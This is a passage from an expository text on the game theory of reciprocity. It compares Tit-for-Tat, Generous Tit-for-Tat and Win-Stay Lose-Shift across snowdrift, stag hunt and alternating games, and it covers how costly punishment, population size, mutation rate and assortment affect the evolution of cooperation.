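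The payoffs from contributing are the same in all three versions. Which version is appropriate depends on the situation, such as whether people who skip a group hunt can see who did their share. The paper therefore also recommends that modellers spell out how the players interact and check their assumptions against observed behaviour. It accepts the use of small models but recommends checking them against a larger, unbiased set of strategies.

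Of the three rules, WSLS best meets this standard because it succeeds at low costs even when the strategy set includes every deterministic memory-one rival. The success of TFT and GTFT depends more on excluding some of their competitors.

Limiting memory to one round is a modelling choice, and it matters most when the benefit is less than twice the cost. With b = 1.8 and c = 1, a defector among WSLS players earns 0.9 per round, while the WSLS players earn 0.8 with each other, so defectors can invade. If the WSLS players apply the same rule to the last two rounds, the defector earns only 0.6.

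## Other payoffs, alternating moves and short games

The results so far are for prisoner's dilemmas in which both players move at once, and mostly for long games. Many real exchanges differ in at least one of these ways. For example, someone who does a neighbour a favour usually gets one back later. These differences can reverse the ranking of TFT, GTFT and WSLS, even if the players behave exactly as before.

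### Four kinds of game

One can sort symmetric games with two moves by which move earns the higher payoff in a single round against a cooperator and which does against a defector.

| Game | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Typical ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect (T > R) | Defect (P > S) | T > R > P > S |
| Snowdrift | Defect (T > R) | Cooperate (S > P) | T > R > S > P |
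| Stag hunt | Cooperate (R > T) | Defect (P > S) | R > T > P > S |
| Harmony | Cooperate (R > T) | Cooperate (S > P) | R > T > S > P |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and one who tries alone gets nothing. In the harmony game, cooperating is always better.

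WSLS players resist defectors in a long game if 2R > T + P. This holds in a snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, where a defector among WSLS players earns 2 per round on average, while they earn 3 from each other. WSLS players can also invade a population of defectors without help from TFT. A lone WSLS player still cooperates every other round, but here it gains 1 each time instead of losing something. It therefore averages 0.5 per round, while the defectors earn 0 from each other.

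There is one new temptation. Because S is above P, a WSLS player who is supposed to defect after the two made different moves can gain in that round by cooperating instead. The delay in returning to mutual cooperation makes this unprofitable if

$$\delta\ge\frac{S-P}{R-P}$$

which is one third here, the same as the usual threshold of (T − R)/(R − P).

### When taking turns is better

When T + S > 2R, two players who take turns exploiting each other average (T + S)/2 per round, which is more than the R they would get from mutual cooperation. In the snowdrift example, raising S from 1 to 2.5 meets this condition, since taking turns then yields 3.25 per round and mutual cooperation yields 3.

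When taking turns cooperating and defecting gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, TFT, GTFT and WSLS players still continue mutual cooperation once they have it. Two TFT players do start taking turns after a mistake, which raises their payoff in these games, but the next mistake can break the pattern. WSLS players recover from mistakes efficiently, but they return to mutual cooperation and its lower payoff.

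Nowak describes two memory-one strategies that do better in such games. SWAP is (½, 0, 1, ½). Its two middle entries are the same as TFT's, so two SWAP players who have made different moves exchange roles in every round. After making the same move, each tosses a coin, and they return to taking turns after two rounds on average. HOLD is (½, 1, 0, ½). Two HOLD players keep their roles until a mistake leads to new coin tosses, so they take turns over long periods.

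People or animals might also learn to take turns without inheriting or copying a strategy for it. *How individuals learn to take turns* simulates players who adjust their behaviour according to their past payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. The players learned to cooperate at the same time when T was 100, and to alternate when T was 500, which gave each of them an average payoff of 100.

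### Which strategies evolve in which games

Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, surveyed all these games in the limit of infinitely many rounds. They used the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies with a small error rate. Starting from a population with a single strategy, they introduced each of the others in small numbers and recorded the stable population that resulted, which could be a mixture of strategies. They then tried to invade each new stable population in the same way until no more appeared. From this map of possible invasions, they calculated where evolution ends up.

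WSLS was the only end point in prisoner's dilemmas with a moderate temptation to defect, and there was no end point when the temptation was high. Nearly every strategy could then invade some population and lose to another, and the population spent most of its time at ALLD or Grim Trigger. Axelrod's payoffs, for which T + P equals 2R, already belong to the high-temptation group. There, defectors gave way to TFT or a close relative, followed by WSLS and then Grim Trigger.

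In harmony games the population nearly always ended up at ALLC. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues point out that ALLC can be a form of win-stay, lose-shift if players are satisfied with only the two highest of the four payoffs. If these are T and R, the rule is (1, 0, 0, 1), the usual WSLS. If they are R and S, a player stays with C after either of them and shifts from D to C after T or P, so the player always cooperates.

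In stag hunts, populations could reach several end points, depending on the order in which mutants appeared. ALLC was generally the most frequent, but WSLS and Grim Trigger also occurred. Grim Trigger became more important as the payoff for cooperating with a defector fell. In snowdrift games with T + S > 2R, populations settled on mixtures of strategies whose users either swapped roles every round or kept the same ones. Players who were satisfied only with the highest payoff did not succeed in any game, probably because they drive out the players they need to exploit.

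The survey excludes GTFT because its users forgive at random, so the "generosity" in the title does not refer to GTFT. By Molander's formula, some forgiveness is safe in a long game as long as 2R > T + S, whereas WSLS requires 2R > T + P. In a prisoner's dilemma S is below P, so GTFT can resist defectors at temptations that are too high for WSLS. The omission of GTFT matters in these games, where the survey found no lasting winner.

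In a snowdrift game, S is greater than P, and the advantage is reversed. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2.5 and P = 0, a player who alternates between C and D earns at least 3.25 against any GTFT player, but nobody can average more than 3 against a WSLS player.

### Moving in turn

In the alternating game, the players take turns, and each sees the other's last move before choosing. The payoffs are those of the donation game. A memory-one player still responds to the last move of each player, but two such players no longer respond to the same pair of moves.

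This alone breaks WSLS's method of correcting errors. In the table, player A moves first and defects by mistake on the third move.

| Pair | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| Firm-but-Fair | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |

In the simultaneous game, two WSLS players return to C together after both defect. In the alternating game, A sees the mutual defection first and shifts to C alone. B has then defected against a cooperator, which counts as a win, so B stays with D. The two repeat the sequence D, D, C until another mistake, and only one mistake in three restores full cooperation.

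Over a long game with rare mistakes, the WSLS players cooperate half the time and earn 1 per round in the running example. TFT players earn the same, though after a mistake they keep defecting instead of taking turns. A TFT player and a WSLS player recover from a mistake in the alternating game but not in the simultaneous one.

Firm-but-Fair, (1, 0, 1, 1), is the rule that works here. Its users defect only after the other player has exploited them. They accept retaliation for their own defections and cooperate again after mutual defection. In 1994 Marcus Frean, and separately Nowak and Sigmund, simulated evolution in the alternating game. TFT and WSLS did not become established, and the populations often evolved strategies close to Firm-but-Fair, except that players cooperated only some of the time after mutual defection.

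Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the deterministic version, which they call Forgiver, among 26 strategies that need at most two internal states. With b = 3, c = 1, a 5 per cent error rate and 100 rounds, Forgiver players earned about 1.75 per round against each other, while TFT and WSLS players earned little more than 1 against players of the same strategy. The population evolved by the replicator equation from 10,000 random starting points. From 77 per cent of these it reached a stable alliance that was 83 per cent Forgiver, and from the rest it ended in Grim Trigger or ALLD.

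TFT and ALLC players both earn slightly more against Forgiver players than Forgiver players earn with each other, so the alliance always contains other strategies. WSLS survives in it at 0.4 per cent by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. At b = 2, only a third of the starting points led to cooperation. Forgiver players cooperate with a defector every other move, and Zagorsky and colleagues show that ALLD can't invade them in an infinite game if

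$$\frac bc>\frac{2+\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is 2 when errors are very rare, as for WSLS in the simultaneous game, and about 2.3 at a 5 per cent error rate.

### Why players must forgive at random

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, identified exactly which memory-one strategies can sustain cooperation in the infinite alternating game. They proved that someone facing a memory-one player loses nothing by responding only to that player's last move. One can therefore test whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium by comparing it only with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and Anti-Tit-for-Tat.

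Without errors, the conditions for sustaining cooperation are the same in the alternating game as in the simultaneous game. With errors, very few strategies can sustain it. They must always cooperate after the other player's C, and after mutual defection they must cooperate with a specific probability, which approaches 1 − c/b as errors become rare.

A simple calculation gives this probability. Suppose that both players have just defected and that the other will cooperate with probability q each time mutual defection continues. A player can cooperate immediately, at a cost of c. Or the player can wait for the other to do so, which saves c but loses an average of (1 − q)/q rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth b − c. The two options are equally good if

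$$c=(b-c)\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

which means q = 1 − c/b. If q were higher, TFT mutants who wait would do better than the residents. If it were lower, ALLC mutants who cooperate at once would.

After being exploited, players may cooperate with any probability from 0 up to about 1 − c/b. At the upper end, the strategy is GTFT at its maximum safe forgiveness. At the lower end, it is what Park and colleagues call Stochastic Firm-but-Fair, or (1, 0, 1, ⅔) in the running example with rare errors. Of all these strategies, defectors earn the least against this one, at 1.2 per round compared with 2 against the GTFT player.

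None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, because ALLC and TFT mutants do exactly as well as the residents and can spread by drift. WSLS can be stable in the simultaneous game when players make errors, so one would expect cooperation to be less secure when they alternate. In Park and colleagues' simulations of 100 players, alternating moves led to less cooperation when the error rate was 2 per cent, but the two versions of the game produced almost the same amount without errors. Players also cooperated less when chance decided who moved next than when they took regular turns, although they used similar strategies.

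### Seeing the other player's move

Some situations fall between the simultaneous and the alternating game, because a player sometimes sees the other's move in time to react. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, gave each player the same probability of seeing the other's current move before choosing. This probability can be at most one half, because only one of the two players can choose second.

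A memory-one strategy now needs 12 probabilities, four each for when the player sees C, sees D or sees nothing. The researchers ran 80 simulations of a very large population for each level of visibility, with Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The table gives the average percentage of the population using each strategy. WSLS here includes players who cooperate at least two-thirds of the time after mutual defection, and "generous WSLS" covers looser variants.

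| Probability of seeing the move | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 62.9 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Generous WSLS | 0 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 6.0 |
| GTFT | 36.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Firm-but-Fair | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Leader-Follower | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 17.8 |
| Short-lived strategies | 0.5 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 59.8 | 66.7 |

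GTFT almost disappears once players see one in ten of the other player's moves before choosing their own. It loses out to cautious cooperators, who defect when they see the other player defect and otherwise always cooperate. They have some protection against defectors without having to retaliate for past moves.

WSLS does well up to a visibility of 0.3, but from 0.4 onwards cooperation becomes rare. One reason is a treacherous variant of WSLS, whose users defect whenever they see the other player's move. This variant beats WSLS at any visibility above zero but is weak against other strategies, and at high visibility Leader-Follower quickly replaces it. When two Leader-Follower players meet, whoever moves first defects and the other, seeing this, cooperates. They average (T + S)/2, or 2.5, close enough to the 3 from mutual cooperation to make Leader-Follower a safe choice. When Unakafov and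 colleagues raised R to 3.2 or more, cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility.

The effect is the opposite in a coordination game, such as when two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different concerts. In a single round with the payoffs studied, there are three equilibria if the probability of seeing the other's choice is below one third. Above one third there is only one, in which players insist on their own preference unless they see the other insisting. In the repeated game, the Leader-Follower strategy made up 26 per cent of the population when the probability of seeing the other's choice was 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.4 and all of it at 0.5.

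### Short games

All three rules rely on future rounds to make defection unprofitable, so they all suffer when the game is likely to end soon. TFT suffers least. For GTFT, the highest safe probability of forgiveness in the donation game becomes

$$q<1-\frac{c}{\delta b}$$

which falls to zero as δ approaches c/b. At that point only TFT is left. The next table gives this limit for the running example without errors, together with the share of a large population that each strategy needs to do better than ALLD. For WSLS this share is c/(δ(b − c)).

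| Average rounds | δ | Highest safe q | TFT needs | GTFT (q = 1/3) needs | WSLS needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 6% | 33% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 50% | cannot | cannot |

Correcting errors is also less useful in short games. In a game that lasts four rounds on average, with a 1 per cent error rate, two TFT players cooperate in 96 per cent of their moves and two GTFT players in 98 per cent. This difference of 2 percentage points compares with 47 in an infinite game.

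First moves matter much more, however. Two WSLS players who both open with D cooperate from the second round on, and if only one opens with D, they cooperate from the third. Without errors, two TFT players never recover from either opening. Even WSLS's quick recovery takes up much of a short game, because the first two rounds make up 44 per cent of play when games last four rounds on average, compared with 19 per cent when they average ten.

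Cooperation is also less likely to evolve than one would expect from the thresholds in the table. In Park and colleagues' simulations, it was unlikely to evolve in games of fewer than about ten rounds, whether players moved simultaneously or took turns.

### Adding costly punishment

A player in these games can retaliate against a defection only by defecting. People can also harm a defector more severely, at their own expense. Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2009), in *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment*, added a third move, in which a player gives up α of its payoff to reduce the other player's by β. They considered only reactive strategies.

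If punishing costs more than cooperating (α > c), the only cooperative Nash equilibrium is GTFT, which doesn't use punishment. The abstract by Rand and colleagues gives this condition the other way round, but comparing the two moves supports the version here. Against players who always return cooperation, cooperating costs c and gets their best response. Punishing can't get a better response, so it is worthwhile only if it costs no more than c. When α is below c, there are infinitely many cooperative equilibria, and some of them involve punishment. They can even exist when b is less than c, where ordinary reciprocity would fail.

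The simulations were less favourable to punishment than this analysis. Rand and colleagues used populations of 50 with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 4, and a defector took 1 from the other player. Players cooperated a great deal both when punishing took very little from the punisher (α = 0.1) and when it took a lot (α = 10). In every case they answered defection with defection much more often than with punishment. When c exceeded b, the option to punish did not sustain cooperation, even though the equilibria exist.

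Rand and colleagues conclude that GTFT prevails over strategies that punish. The winning strategies in the simulations seldom cooperated after a defection, so they were stricter than expected from the equilibrium analysis. WSLS was not among the competing strategies.

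## Population size, mutation rate and strength of selection

Rules such as b > 2c for WSLS and q < 1 − c/b for GTFT assume a large population, and most results on which strategy prevails also assume that mutations are rare. Cooperation is harder in small populations than these rules imply, but it can be much easier in large populations with frequent mutation.

### Small populations

In a small population, refusing to help has a second advantage. A player who withholds a favour saves c, and one of the N − 1 competitors goes without b, which lowers the competitors' average by b/(N − 1). Receiving a favour likewise brings b and costs the competitors an average of c/(N − 1). Selection depends on how a player does compared with the others, so a lone mutant faces the same incentives as in a very large population with a benefit-to-cost ratio of

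$$\frac{b'}{c'}=\frac{(N-1)b+c}{(N-1)c+b}$$

In the running example, where b/c is 3, this gives:

| Population size | Effective ratio | Highest safe q for GTFT | WSLS earns more than a lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | none | no |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.29 | no |
| 5 | 1.86 | 0.46 | no |
| 7 | 2.11 | 0.53 | yes |
| 10 | 2.33 | 0.57 | yes |
| 100 | 2.92 | 0.66 | yes |
| Very large | 3.00 | 0.67 | yes |

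With two players the ratio is 1 whatever the values of b and c, so selection never favours helping the only competitor. Hilbe and colleagues call this selection for spite, and it explains why rivals do well in very small populations. Population size has a similar effect in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spiteful behaviour under strong selection was less common among 100 players than among 10 or 20.

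When Hilbe and colleagues let mutants use any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortioners only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, strategies close to WSLS took over and average payoffs rose.

Population size also affects which of two strategies is more common in the long run. *Outlearning extortioners* gives the condition for strategy A to be more common than strategy B:

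$$(N-2)\pi_{AA}+N\pi_{AB}>N\pi_{BA}+(N-2)\pi_{BB}$$

For example, a computer-trained strategy called PSO Gambler always loses to an extortioner in a population of two, but with Axelrod's payoffs selection favours it in any population of three or more. For WSLS against ALLD in a long donation game without errors, the condition becomes

$$\frac bc>\frac{3N-4}{N-4}$$

when there are more than four players. The required ratio is 4.33 for ten players and 3.08 for a hundred, and it approaches the familiar 3 as the population grows. With four players or fewer, no benefit is large enough.

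Under pairwise comparison, this condition is the same at every mutation rate. With three or more strategies, however, the mutation rate can determine whether a population cooperates.

### Frequent mutation

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated 100 players who could use any reactive strategy. In each generation, every player either switched to a random strategy, with a probability equal to the mutation rate, or compared payoffs with a randomly chosen role model. The benefit b was 1 and β was 10.

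When mutations were very rare, there was little cooperation once c exceeded half of b. At a mutation rate of 1 per cent, cooperation was common even at some of these higher costs, where WSLS, the best-known memory-one strategy, can't resist defectors. Cooperation was most common at mutation rates between 1 and 3 per cent for reactive strategies and between 3 and 5 per cent for memory-one strategies, depending on the cost.

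If every update is a mutation, strategies are random and players cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops almost to zero, then rises sharply when the rate reaches around 10 per cent. It falls again when mutations become very rare, at around one in 10,000 updates.

The same pattern appeared when players remembered two rounds and used deterministic strategies with a 0.1 per cent error rate. At low costs they cooperated at both low and intermediate mutation rates, and at very high costs they hardly cooperated at either. At costs between these, they cooperated only at intermediate mutation rates.

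### Why a mixture of strategies helps

Tkadlec and colleagues explain these results with just three strategies: ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. In one of their examples, b is 1, c is 0.7 and q is 0.1, which gives the following payoffs to the row player:

| | Against ALLD | Against GTFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALLC | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At very high mutation rates, each strategy makes up about a third of the population. Defectors then earn 0.37 on average, GTFT players 0.18 and ALLC players −0.03. Selection favours the defectors because mutation keeps supplying unconditional cooperators for them to exploit. This is why cooperation drops at first as the mutation rate falls from 100 per cent.

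At moderate rates, mutation helps cooperation in two ways. First, it makes it easier for a population to escape defection. GTFT players do better than defectors only once they make up about 26 per cent of a large population. If mutations are rare, the descendants of a single GTFT player have to reach that level by luck. If 3 per cent of updates are mutations, new GTFT players keep arriving while selection removes them, so a population of 100 has about three at any time, and they need less luck to reach that level.

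Mutation also protects GTFT from neutral drift towards ALLC. Defectors can invade once ALLC players make up more than 22 per cent of the cooperators, and without mutation a single ALLC player's descendants have about a one in 23 chance of becoming that numerous among 100 players. But if mutation keeps a share z of the population defecting, GTFT players earn

$$(1-q)\,c\,z$$

more than ALLC players, because they help defectors only one time in ten. With 2 per cent defectors, this comes to about 0.013 per round. The protection also adjusts itself to some extent, because an increase in ALLC allows a few more defectors to survive, which increases GTFT's advantage.

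If mutants could only be ALLD or GTFT, the drop and recovery would disappear. With rare mutations, a large population would then cooperate almost all the time if q was below (b − c)/(b + c), which is 0.18 in this example. Rare mutation is therefore so harmful to cooperation because a cooperative population can easily return to defection through ALLC.

Defectors can have this protective effect without passing on their behaviour. Tkadlec and colleagues let players sometimes use a random strategy in a game without adopting it permanently. Cooperation still increased, but by less than with heritable mutation. In the three-strategy model, these temporary changes could replace mutation when c was 0.6, but when c was 0.7 they never raised cooperation above 50 per cent.

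More mutation doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, populations of 100 players with β = 2 cooperated in 82.5 per cent of moves without mutation, 81.7 per cent at a mutation rate of 1 per cent and 75.6 per cent at a rate of 30 per cent. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty from eight runs per setting. When populations already cooperate this much without mutation, there is little defection for mutation to disrupt.

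### Larger populations and other games

Nowak's 2026 study combined frequent mutation with much larger populations. This was feasible because each player chose one partner per generation instead of playing everyone. Since others could also choose them, players took part in two games on average, and they compared their total payoffs. Letting players choose up to 100 partners made no noticeable difference.

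The study set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from −7 to 9 and S from −8 to 8 in steps of one, which gave 289 games. Success meant reaching the highest possible average payoff, which required full cooperation when T + S was below 2R and taking turns when it was above.

| Available strategies | Population | Mutation rate | Prisoner's dilemmas | Stag hunts | Harmony games | Snowdrift games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
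| Memory-one | 100 | 0.01% | some | many | some | some |
| Memory-one | 1,000 | 1% | all | all | all | few |
| 16 near-deterministic memory-one | 1,000 | 1% | none | some | some | none |
| Memory-two | 1,000 | 1% | all | all | all | all |
| 65,536 near-deterministic memory-two | 1,000 | 1% | all | all | all | all |

In individual runs with memory-two strategies, a few games fell short of the maximum, but all 289 reached it when Nowak averaged ten runs.

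In every prisoner's dilemma in this set, T is at least 2, so T + P is at least 2R and defectors can invade WSLS. In the donation games, this corresponds to c/b values from 1/2 to 8/9. The populations therefore cooperated across a range of costs at which earlier models with rare mutation mostly predicted defection.

It also helps explain why the 16 near-deterministic memory-one strategies are not enough. WSLS is the only one that combines cooperation and retaliation with a quick recovery from mistakes, but defectors can invade it at these payoffs. Players need intermediate probabilities of cooperating to forgive some defections without forgiving too many. Alternatively, players who remember two rounds can base their forgiveness on a longer record.

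### The trap in snowdrift games

The memory-one populations that failed in snowdrift games could have succeeded with SWAP, an available strategy in which players exchange roles every round once they have made different moves. When Nowak started populations with random versions of SWAP, they reached the maximum payoff in every game. Populations that started with random strategies usually ended up with versions of HOLD, in which players keep their roles for long periods.

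HOLD can also achieve the maximum, but only if players toss a fair coin to decide who takes which role. If T is higher than S, each player would prefer to be the one who defects. A mutant who defects until the other player gives in therefore does better than a player who tosses a coin. Selection leads to strategies close to (0, 1, 0, 0), and when two players with such strategies meet, neither gives in except by mistake. They spend about half their time in mutual defection and earn about half the maximum.

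If S is higher than T, each player prefers to be the only one cooperating. The population then ends up close to (1, 1, 0, 1), whose users spend too much time in mutual cooperation. HOLD remains efficient only when S equals T, because players then don't care which role they have. Otherwise, SWAP players can't invade once these inefficient versions of HOLD are established, which Nowak calls the "Hold-trap".

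Random starting populations probably fall into this trap because HOLD does better against random opponents than SWAP does. A HOLD player and a random opponent make different moves in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with 51 per cent for a SWAP player. HOLD therefore earns more whenever S + T exceeds R + P, as it does in every snowdrift game.

Nowak found the trap only in a less typical kind of snowdrift game, where S was greater than R, so that cooperating alone earned more than cooperating together. In the usual story, clearing the road alone is worse than sharing the work. In these more typical games, memory-one populations reached the maximum payoff, whether that required full cooperation or taking turns.

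### Which mutants appear

Nowak's results also depend on a supply of mutants with very reliable responses. Each of a mutant's four probabilities was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.9999 or a random value in between, so one mutant in 81 was as close to TFT as the model allowed. Ten mutants arose per generation in a population of 1,000, so one of these appeared about every eight generations.

If all values were equally likely, only about one mutant in a hundred million would have all four probabilities within 0.01 of TFT's. Even a difference that small can matter, because a player who cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation breaks it off a hundred times as often as one who cooperates with probability 0.9999. Without the bias towards extreme values, populations failed to reach the maximum payoff in many games.

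Mutants could also differ from the residents in every response, which may be unrealistic for genes or habits that change gradually. García and Traulsen found less cooperation when mutation changed individual responses of an existing strategy than when it produced a completely new one.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* shows how serious this problem can be. Reciprocity could spread among simulated robots if it was a single mutation away from defection. Small populations then cycled, while large ones settled into a mostly cooperative mixture. Reciprocity also lasted in all 15 simulations in which the researchers added about one reciprocating robot per generation. But it never arose without their help, and most robots remained defectors. More frequent mutation can help only if it produces reciprocators.

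### Too much mutation or selection

Nowak looked more closely at the donation game with c/b = 0.95, in which mutual cooperation earns each player only 5 per cent of the benefit. With β = 10 and very rare mutation, periods of defection lasted about 80,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and 270,000 in a population of 100. At a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

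The effect of mutation on the length of cooperative periods depended on population size. Among 100 players, any increase in the mutation rate shortened these periods. Among 1,000 players, they were longest at a rate of about 0.03 per cent. They then lasted around 50,000 generations, two and a half times as long as with very rare mutation. A large population can contain many kinds of reciprocators alongside a few defectors, which slows the drift towards ALLC. In a small population, the same mutants can more easily end cooperation by chance.

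At high enough mutation rates, random changes replace successful strategies faster than imitation can spread them. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population spent more than 90 per cent of its time cooperating at mutation rates from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. At mutation rates above 5 per cent, it spent nearly all its time at intermediate levels of cooperation.

Selection can also be too weak or too strong for cooperation. At β = 0.1, payoffs had so little influence that cooperation was essentially absent. At β = 10,000, players almost never copied anyone who earned less, which made it much harder for a few reciprocators to increase by luck in a population of defectors. A population of 1,000 could still cooperate most of the time, but only if the mutation rate was at least about 0.6 per cent. A population of 100 cooperated at most 15 per cent of the time.

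The results also depend on the error rate. Most of Nowak's simulations allowed error rates as low as one in 10,000. When the minimum was about 1 per cent, the rate in most of the examples above, populations no longer reached the maximum in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas. Ending the game after 1,000 rounds on average made little difference, but this doesn't show that the results would hold in games of ten rounds.

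### When the cost approaches the benefit

In the donation game with b = 1, the payoffs of two players who cooperate at rates x and y satisfy

$$\pi_1+\pi_2=(1-c)(x+y),\qquad \pi_1-\pi_2=(1+c)(y-x)$$

As c approaches 1, the two players gain almost nothing from mutual cooperation, but whoever cooperates less still earns more than the other. When c equals 1, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, and no strategy, whatever its memory length, can make cooperation a best reply.

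Populations came close to this limit. Cooperation stayed high up to a c/b of 0.997, where mutual cooperation earns 0.003 per round, and collapsed at 0.998. These runs used populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and the larger ones did better.

At such costs, cooperation required sufficiently strong selection. At c/b = 0.99, the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection differ by 0.01. A player comparing them would copy the strategy with the higher payoff with probability 0.52 if β = 10, and 0.73 if β = 100. With β = 100, a population of 1,000 cooperated at this cost. With β = 10, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500, and even with 100,000 players the average payoff was 91 per cent of the maximum.

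### Judging strategies by recent payoffs

Most models assume that players compare average payoffs over all rounds and all partners, even if they remember only one round while playing. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) studied what happens when players compare only the payoff from their last round.

Suppose that a defector appears in a large population of GTFT players. The GTFT players' last payoff is almost always b − c. The defector's is b if the other player happened to cooperate in that round and 0 if not. Under very strong selection, only the order of the payoffs matters, so the defector looks more successful whenever the last payoff was b. This happens with probability 1 − δ + δq. GTFT resists the defector if that probability is below one half, or

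$$q<1-\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

The limit on q does not depend on b or c. In a very long game, it is one half even if cooperation is extremely valuable, whereas comparing average payoffs would allow any q up to 1 − c/b. No q is safe unless players expect more than two rounds on average.

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players using reactive strategies, with rare mutation, β = 1 and an average game length of 1,000 rounds. The percentages are average cooperation rates:

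| Payoffs compared | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all rounds and partners | 52% | 98% |
| Last round only | 37% | 51% |

Defection was also harder to escape when players compared only their last payoff. At the higher benefit, it then took an average of 798 mutants to replace ALLD, versus 159 when players compared averages. Stronger selection increased cooperation when players used averages but reduced it when they used the last payoff, because they then reacted more strongly to luck.

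In the simulations, players who remembered two payoffs instead of one cooperated almost as much as those who used full averages. A defector who received help in only one of the last two rounds has an average payoff of b/2, which is less than b − c if b exceeds 2c. In that case, the defector looks better only if it received help in both rounds. In a very long game this has probability q², which is below one half if q is below 0.71. The limit is the same if the two payoffs come from different partners.

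Players who judged by their average payoff over a whole game with one partner also did nearly as well, and their limit on q was again 1 − c/b. Nowak's players use this kind of information, since each of their few games is scored by its long-run average payoff. His results therefore assume that players can judge how well a strategy did over a whole game, but not that they know how it does against everyone.

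## Populations in which like meets like or neighbours meet

Relatives often live close together, people tend to copy those around them, and partners who treat each other well stay together. In each case, players meet others with their own strategy more often than by chance. This helps TFT spread among defectors. It may also help cooperators keep defectors out, depending on how strategies are passed on.

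### Assortment

Assortment, r, is the extra chance of meeting one's own strategy. If a strategy makes up a share x of the population, its users meet each other with probability

$$r+(1-r)x$$

Players meet at random when r is 0 and meet only players with the same strategy when r is 1. When a strategy is rare, x is close to zero, so its users still meet each other with a probability of about r.

A few TFT players among ALLD players earn b − c per round with each other and lose c(1 − δ) per round to defectors, who themselves earn about 0. The TFT players therefore do better if r(b − c) exceeds (1 − r)c(1 − δ), which means

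$$r>\frac{c(1-\delta)}{b-\delta c}$$

In a single round, the condition is r > c/b, which biologists call Hamilton's rule when r measures relatedness. In the running example, r must therefore exceed one third. Repetition lowers this threshold to 0.2 at δ = 0.5, 0.048 at δ = 0.9 and 0.005 at δ = 0.99. With random meeting at δ = 0.9, TFT spreads only if it makes up more than 5.6 per cent of the population. With r above 0.048, even the first few TFT players have an advantage.

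### A little assortment and a lot of repetition

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) combined assortment with repetition in simulations where mutation could produce any finite automaton. Without assortment, populations kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. No equilibrium withstood indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant opens the way for another mutant. With only a little assortment, repeated games led to high levels of conditional cooperation.

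The calculation above suggests that a little assortment has a large effect because it lets reciprocators invade a population of defectors directly, so they no longer need a neutral mutant to spread first.

Assortment also slows the return to defection, though the effect is smaller. Among TFT and ALLC players, a rare defector meets another defector with probability r, and earns nothing when it does. In the running example with δ = 0.9, defectors can invade once ALLC players make up 63 per cent of the cooperators if r is 0, 71 per cent if r is 0.1 and 81 per cent if r is 0.2. Once r exceeds one third, defectors can't invade even a population made up entirely of ALLC players.

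At that level of assortment, cooperation doesn't need repetition. According to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society summary of the study, cooperation evolved when players were highly clustered and repetition was rare. With such high clustering, a lot of repetition could reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can also protect uncooperative behaviour.

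For example, suppose that r is 0.4 and the residents cooperate only every other round, defecting forever against anyone who departs from this pattern. In a long game they earn 1 per round. Mutants who try to cooperate in every round earn 2 when they meet each other, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and at best about 0 from the residents. Their average is 0.8, so they can't invade. In a one-round game, the same assortment would let cooperators replace defectors.

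The case for a little assortment is strongest when players make no mistakes, because errors leave few mutants exactly neutral.

### Leaving a bad partner

Assortment can also arise among players who meet at random, if they can leave their partners. Suppose half the population cooperates and leaves anyone who defects, while the other half always defects and never leaves. A tenth of all pairs also separate by chance after each round. New pairs form at random, but a pair of cooperators lasts ten rounds on average and a mixed pair only one. Cooperators therefore spend 91 per cent of their rounds with each other.

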